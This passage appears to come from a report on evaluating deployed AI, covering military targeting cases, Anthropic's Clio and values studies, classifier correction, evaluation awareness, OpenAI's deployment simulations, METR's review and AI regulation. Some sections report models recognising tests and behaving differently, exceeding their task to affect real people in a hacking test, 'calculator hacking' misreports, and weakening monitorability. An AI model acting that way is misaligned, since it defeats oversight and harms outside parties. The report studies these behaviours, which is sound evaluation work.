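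| The crew had a minute to act and believed a missile was coming | A drill can reproduce the minute but not the danger |

Choosing these tests is easier in hindsight, because nobody knew in 2002 which faults would coincide. The safeguards were also linked. Without its communications equipment, the battery had a poorer view of the airspace, and it may also have had trouble obtaining the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft. As with the guard and the gun, multiplying the separate failure rates would have greatly understated the danger.

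According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills controllers needed to track aircraft had also weakened because they had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. These controllers would have done well on a test that included only missiles.

The US and British summaries differ in emphasis. US officials said that a failure in the Tornado's transponder caused the Patriot to misidentify it, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found a transponder fault, but treated it as one of eight contributory factors. This difference affects the remedy, because repairing transponders would leave the software's broad definition of a missile in place. The Defense Science Board wanted a fix for Mode IV, better sharing of information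 between air-defence systems, and more control for Patriot operators. Even with access to classified material, the board often had too little data to establish exact causes.

Friendly fire against aircraft has continued. During the 2024–25 deployment of the carrier USS Truman, one of its escort ships shot down an American F/A-18, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

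### Evidence from current wars

War produces evidence that no exercise can, and Ukraine has begun to share its evidence with developers. In January 2026 it set up the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and validate algorithms on war data (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 companies had access, according to the Ukrainian news report *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (УНН, 2026). One aim is to detect Shahed-type attack drones.

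In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to a related platform, Avengers Labs. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that the platform's images come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield. Up to 12 British companies may use the data, but only within the platform, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

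Such data can help developers learn from operations much faster. When a new kind of decoy appears at the front, they can test their software on footage of it instead of guessing what it looks like. They should test on footage recorded later than their training footage. If they divide one day's frames at random between training and testing, the two sets will contain nearly the same scenes, and the results will overstate how well the software is prepared for the next month of the war.

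Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. It is unclear what the 70% is a share of, but nobody has a complete list of enemy targets, so the total presumably includes only those that someone eventually found. The figure also does not measure how often the software mistakes a civilian car or an empty shed for a target. Evaluators can seldom inspect a site behind enemy lines after a strike, so they lack ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was there.

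Survivorship bias also distorts the records, because the worst failures may leave no data. Suppose 1,000 drones each film the same number of targets, and jamming destroys the footage from 400 of them. The AI identifies 90% of the targets on the flights whose footage survives but only 30% on the jammed flights. The archive will show a success rate of 90%, although the true rate is 66%. Soldiers' reports can have the same gap, because a unit whose equipment failed may not have survived to report it.

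In the United States, the largest body of experience comes from Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in images and combines intelligence for people who choose targets. More than 100,000 personnel use its main software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The AI was right that a vehicle was there, so a test that counted detected vehicles would have scored the detection as a success. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a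 second review. Anyone who evaluates AI against official records that omit such cases will overrate it.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. This before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from those of other changes. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate there either. Even a lower error rate would not guarantee less harm. If AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1% but lets a force carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistakes rises from two to ten.

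### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, that the US military had earlier classified as a naval facility. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, though accounts of the death toll differ. Maven, the military's AI targeting system, included Anthropic's Claude model at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

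Accounts of what caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited CNN's sources, who said that the platform for developing targets contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

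By September, US media were reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site's use had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

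These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An outdated record is a human error, and Maven may have processed it as the company intended. But if staff relied on the software to catch outdated records and the company never meant it to, the human-AI system had no working safeguard against them. The Pentagon could have found this out in peacetime by planting 50 outdated records in a training exercise and counting how many the staff or the software caught.

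It is less clear whether staff ignored warnings or waited for warnings that never came. The reports may concern different programs or different people. Logs could probably settle this, but in July military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

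Delay makes the findings less useful as well as less public. The Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Some of the findings may describe software that the Pentagon has already replaced by the time the people who run Maven can read them in full.

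### Operating beyond the tests

Boardman and McNeish point out that people can't always supervise a system as it runs. An enemy may jam communications, events may move too fast, or there may be more machines than people can watch. People then have to control the system beforehand, by limiting when, where and how it may act and by setting conditions that make it abort.

At the compound, the commander could allow automatic fire for ten minutes at a time, within 500 metres of the wall and never towards the village. The British inquiry similarly wanted Patriot's definition of hostile missiles to be based on the known threat from Iraq instead of every missile type in the world. This narrower operating domain would make Patriot less likely to fire at a Tornado, but the system might also fail to respond to a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

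Software can also check while it runs whether conditions still resemble those in the tests. If the trials covered up to ten drones and crowd-position data up to two seconds old, it can alert the commander when an eleventh drone appears or the data is three seconds old. Such checks catch only differences someone thought to measure. They are also weak if busy people can dismiss the alerts, as CNN's sources say happened before the Minab strike.

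A stronger check would block any target without a recent image until an analyst had examined one. If that took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about 60 analysts working an eight-hour day. That staffing seems small compared with the resources an air campaign requires. Without such a check, speed can make human approval meaningless. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

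When a check fails, the system needs something safe to fall back on. A driverless car can often stop, but ceasing fire at the compound lets the drones through. The base can make ceasing fire safer before any attack, for instance by building shelters outside the wall for people who arrive on foot. That might protect refugees better than a more accurate gun would. The hospital can fall back on its paper warning score. It could decide in advance to return to paper whenever more than a fifth of blood results are over six hours late, and practise the change once a year.

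The first use in untested conditions is also the first test, so operators should collect evidence from it as they would from a trial. The system should save its data automatically, and if the fighting allows, someone should review every use before the next one, even when nobody seems to have been hurt. Boardman and McNeish include reviews of system behaviour and failure reports among the means of control after deployment. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system, such as interviews with survivors, because a car full of labourers may appear in the system's logs only as a vehicle.

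### Whether to wait for better evidence

Some systems will remain untested in the conditions that matter most, and someone has to decide whether to use them anyway. Elands and colleagues say the risk of deploying a system that reflects human values incompletely must be weighed against the harm of not deploying it. Patriot crews, for example, killed three allied airmen but also engaged nine ballistic missiles, and keeping the system out of Iraq because nobody had tested it in such crowded skies might have led to more deaths. The alternative is often untested too. For instance, nobody has measured how often exhausted soldiers with rifles would hit refugees while shooting at drones.

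The opposing view is that a system should not be used if nobody can measure its risk. Without a known upper limit on the harm, nobody can know that the benefit is larger. The people at risk may be refugees or schoolchildren who never agreed to its use and gain nothing from it. Armed forces can also claim urgency in every war, so a rule with an exception for urgency will rarely stop anything. And commanders may never learn how many civilians a system killed, though they usually learn how many of their own soldiers it saved.

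A rough calculation shows what the disagreement can turn on. Suppose 40 drones approach the compound, and one in ten of those that get through injures a refugee. Ceasing fire then leads to four injuries. Automatic mode stops 30 drones, so the ten that get through injure one person, but each of its 40 engagements also has a chance *p* of injuring a refugee:

expected injuries in automatic mode = 1 + 40 × *p*

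Automatic mode is better than ceasing fire as long as *p* is below 7.5%. After 60 clean exercise engagements, the upper limit on *p* is about 5%, which gives three expected injuries, so the system passes. But if real attacks double that rate to 10%, the expected number is five and ceasing fire would be better. The commander can decide without an exact error rate for combat, but she needs good reason to believe that combat won't make the system much worse than the exercises suggested. If nobody can offer such a reason, the base should not use automatic mode near refugees.

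The case for acting on little evidence is strongest when people will otherwise die within minutes, and when the system operates briefly in a small area where its users will see their mistakes. It is much weaker for choosing buildings to bomb, because there is usually time for an analyst to check a new photograph first. In Minab, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

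## General-purpose AI models, which have no fixed task and can recognise tests

The hospital's alert predicts one thing, so its evaluators know which events to count. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, has no fixed task. Nurses might use an assistant to draft a discharge letter, check a dose, rewrite the rota or ask whether to change careers. A wrong dose is a clear failure, but the career question has no agreed right answer. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask, either. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also do harm through its actions.

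Evaluators therefore have to sample real use, find out what people are doing, and classify the conversations before they count anything, instead of starting with one indicator and collecting data for it.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to study how people use AI assistants. People send these assistants millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read, and many are private. The tool therefore uses AI models to read the conversations and shows analysts only groups of similar ones.

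A model first describes each conversation, noting details such as the language and the task. Software turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then uses the embeddings to sort the descriptions into groups. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad group such as "writing assistance" to a narrower one such as help with a dark comedy. Analysts can also look for groups in which Claude refused many requests.

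Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that describes the conversations and the model that summarises the groups both have instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A last model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private, including details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. But Tamkin and colleagues could not easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy because the summaries are free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged the protection by studying how to extract private information from such summaries.

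To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found problems that nobody had specified beforehand, including a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse like this may not be visible in any single conversation.

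The minimum group size hides rare events as well as private ones. If Claude gave one person dangerous medical advice, the results would either include that conversation in a large group about health or omit it. The published results also exclude business customers, so they would not cover nurses who used Claude through a hospital's account.

### Comparing expressed values with intended ones

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Clio's methods to find out which values Claude expressed in practice. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each answer. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping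 the role, the label might be "personal agency".

This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 120. Values varied with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

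Huang and colleagues matched many of these values to the intended three, for instance "child safety" to harmlessness and "epistemic humility" to honesty. They conclude that this helps establish that Claude generally behaves as intended. The evidence is weak because the three intended values are so broad that almost any respectable label will fit one of them, and nobody had specified beforehand what result would count as a failure. An answer can also express concern for a patient's wellbeing while recommending the wrong dose.

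Human reviewers agreed that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This checked the labels the model gave, but not whether it missed other values. The study was more useful for finding exceptions, because a few rare and undesirable values pointed to conversations in which users might have got around Claude's safeguards. The researchers passed these to Anthropic's safety teams.

### Correcting a classifier's count

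A figure such as 3.0% is the share of conversations that a classifier labelled, which may differ from the share that truly belong in the category. Suppose a classifier looks for harmful medical advice and flags 3% of conversations. Tests on conversations with known answers show that it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The flagged share then combines two groups:

share flagged = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

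Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (share flagged − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged) = (3 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) ≈ 1.3%

In 100,000 conversations, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 1,026 | 256 | 1,282 |
| Other conversations | 1,974 | 96,744 | 98,718 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Only about a third of the flags are right, and the uncorrected figure is more than double the true rate. It can also understate a trend. If the flagged share rises from 3% to 4% while the classifier's error rates stay the same, the true rate has doubled.

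The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the 2% comes from 20 wrong flags among 1,000 harmless conversations, the real rate of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the true rate of harmful advice anywhere from zero to 2.3%. Measuring the rate of wrong flags to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 harmless conversations. It takes less work to have experts read 300 of the flagged conversations. If 103 were flagged correctly, harmful advice makes up at least about 0.9% of all conversations, before counting any cases that the classifier missed. Both methods require people to read some conversations, so evaluators need users who agree to this, or artificial conversations that resemble real ones.

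For very rare events, the correction stops working, and a person or an AI model has to review every flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flags, and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of records that included the fourth incident.

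### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

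*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to think about being tested and act on it. Researchers can measure the ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. In a 2025 study by Needham and others, which *EvalDetectBench* describes, nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, while guessing would score 0.5. These scores depend on details of the method, including which model produced the transcripts.

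The tendency is harder to measure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal signals of six models. The classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. But it may have been detecting differences in wording and format, and an internal difference doesn't show that a model acts on it.

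A model's awareness of being tested can rise during training. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged opportunities to misbehave that closely resembled some of its training material. The share of cases in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of an OpenAI model. OpenAI's training was meant to improve the model's abilities, so keeping alignment tests out of the training material may not be enough to prevent this.

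A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort their results. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of the situations it takes to be real but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests.

measured rate = share recognised × 1% + share not recognised × 5%

If the model recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.2%, and if a later version recognises 80%, they measure 1.8%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, although the later version would behave just as badly as the earlier one in situations it took to be real.

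In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models did this far less when Anthropic and AISI tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The drop alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since either could produce it.

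*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside organisation refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The refusal was sensible, since a good score would have meant little but might still have reassured people.

### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to build tests from real use, so that they contain little a model could recognise as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) explains how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after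 release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

The researchers compared how easily GPT-5.2's conversations could pass for real use. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test, and other AI monitors read the reasoning.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about the oversight process |
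|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, for example because they looked like exam questions. The simulated conversations looked about as much like tests as real conversations did.

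The forecasts were also fairly accurate. The study covered four releases, about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble. Most forecast rates were within two to five times the real ones.

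For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation, which came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which categories will have them.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a threshold of ten per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.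 They also found their audit would have discovered this behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it, though this is a single, fairly common example.

Outsiders can't normally sample a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that governments and independent researchers also need realistic ways to test models. OpenAI's team therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, the team also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat as a rough check on a company's figures, but not as a replacement for those figures.

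### Rare events and real consequences

A simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. If people had 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily.

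Evaluators can look for rare failures by constructing situations likely to provoke them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, alongside simulation and monitoring. But constructed situations also tend to be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Random samples of real use avoid that problem but miss the rare failures, so developers need both, even when one gives good results.

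The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out what the user does next. The team's early experiments with longer conversations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But harm that builds up over weeks, such as dependence on a flattering assistant, may not be visible in any single reply.

Actions are harder still to simulate. A programming agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and what each tool returns depends on files and services that have since changed. Evaluators can't connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might cause the damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI has another AI model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and to records of earlier tool use. When an AI judge had to pick the real record out of each pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating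 model didn't have the files and earlier records, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

A simulated email server can make a test realistic to the agent, but no real person is at the other end. It can return a plausible confirmation, but it can't show how a stranger would respond to the message or what harm would follow. AISI's test gave the agent real internet access and produced evidence that a closed test might have missed, but it also affected people who had not agreed to take part. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

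A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that thinks it is being tested may act more carefully because it expects to be judged, or less carefully because it thinks nothing is at stake, so evaluators can't assume that test results always err in the same direction.

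All these methods rely on graders, and the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If graders miss more cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall even if the true rate doesn't. Developers would have to keep measuring the share of cases their graders catch, as they would for the classifier of medical advice.

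### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to combine this evidence into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did this for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acting against its developers' intentions could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

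Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the remaining cases. It bases the third claim partly on experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

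In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited. They did not base this conclusion on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

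They found the evidence itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence of how coherent Anthropic's argument is, but it isn't an independent test of the models.

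The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters as much as their agreement. If a gun can't reach the street, bystanders there are safe however poor the guard's judgement is, but they may no longer be safe once the base installs a longer-range gun. Similarly, if a model's risk is low because its abilities are limited, evaluators have to reassess the risk for each more capable model. They need good tests of ability to do this, and a model that recognised those tests might not show all it could do.

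Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the underlying methods are not yet ready for outsiders to audit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If so, more access would only partly help auditors, because they would still lack an agreed measure.

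More access allowed METR to be more specific about another part of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

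## Who judges the evidence and who can stop the system

METR could say more about Anthropic's research after the company shared private data, but Anthropic decided what to share. Most evaluators of deployed AI depend on the operator in the same way. The company or hospital that runs a system holds the logs and knows how often people used it and the circumstances of each failure. The operator also benefits if the evaluation goes well.

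Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence. They don't dismiss an operator's own evaluation, because often only the operator has the data for a technically meaningful one. They want the operator to disclose which data it used, how it defined its measures, how it built the comparison and what it assumed. Outsiders can then dispute those choices, as Teoh and colleagues did in effect by building a different benchmark for Waymo. But disclosure won't reveal records that the operator left out. If the supplier of the hospital's alert omits the nights when the software was down, its report will overstate the alert's performance even if every definition in it is reasonable.

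An independent auditor who can't see a model's training data could miss a serious fault and honestly report finding nothing. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in an AI model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

### Reviewers, auditors, investigators and regulators

| Who judges | What they can see | Interest in the result | Power to stop the system |
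|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Almost everything | Their employer gains from a good result | Whatever management gives them |
| Outside auditors | What the contract allows | The client may choose and pay them | Usually none |
| Accident investigators | Evidence about particular accidents, which they can demand | Little | None, only recommendations |
| Regulators that issue permits | What the rules require, and answers to their questions | Little, but they may face political pressure | They can restrict or suspend a permit |

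A contract can make outside auditors more independent by letting them choose which logs to sample and letting them publish without the client's permission. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review.

The Pentagon has tried to make internal review more independent by separating testers from the programmes that build weapons. Its operational test office oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that it might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes. Unless much of its work was duplication, an office half the size has to examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely.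 Its later reports will also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because reported faults could fall either because weapons improved or because fewer people were checking them.

In the school-bus dispute in Austin, no single organisation had the evidence, independence and power to act. The school district had its own camera footage but could only make requests. NHTSA can order a recall, but only after establishing a defect. Waymo had the fullest data, and only Waymo could have halted the cars the same day.

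### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI two duties once a system is in use. Article 72 requires them to plan how they will collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

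These duties probably have no practical force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The amended *Article 113* delays the sections of the Act that define these systems and set requirements for them. It doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, but it is hard to see which systems they could cover until the definition applies.

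| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Welfare screening | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital alert, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Mostly left to vehicle law |
| Gun used only for military purposes | Outside the Act |
| General-purpose AI model | Rules apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

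One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first providers will need it.

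A system already on the market when its rules start to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This spares hospitals from suddenly losing products they rely on. It also gives suppliers a reason to delay a redesign, even when their own monitoring shows that one is necessary.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

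The European Union has also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These would normally include chat assistants. During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. The office can order the company to explain the system and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

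An office with these powers can have both access and independence, provided it employs people who understand what they find. Under the law, the office must get adequate resources, but the EU's budget determines the amount. The office must also send a company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the rules, which protects companies from mistakes but takes time.

In the United States, reporting duties depend on the product. Since June 2025, NHTSA's crash-reporting order has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Waymo's fleet drives more than two million miles in the four extra days, so a dangerous fault could cause another crash before the agency hears of the first. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly and may leave out those that caused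 damage of $1,000 or less. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

American hospitals have ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer that a medical device may have contributed to a death. They must also tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent substantial harm to others. The FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, though manufacturers usually recall devices themselves.

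All these deadlines start only when someone suspects the device, and a nurse may not suspect it if an alarm fails silently. Routine measurement would help, but in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV did this by restricting two permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

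The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Early that month, three of them had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past Highway Patrol officers slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV added that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May.

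Waymo replied that the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company called them "largely isolated incidents". It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

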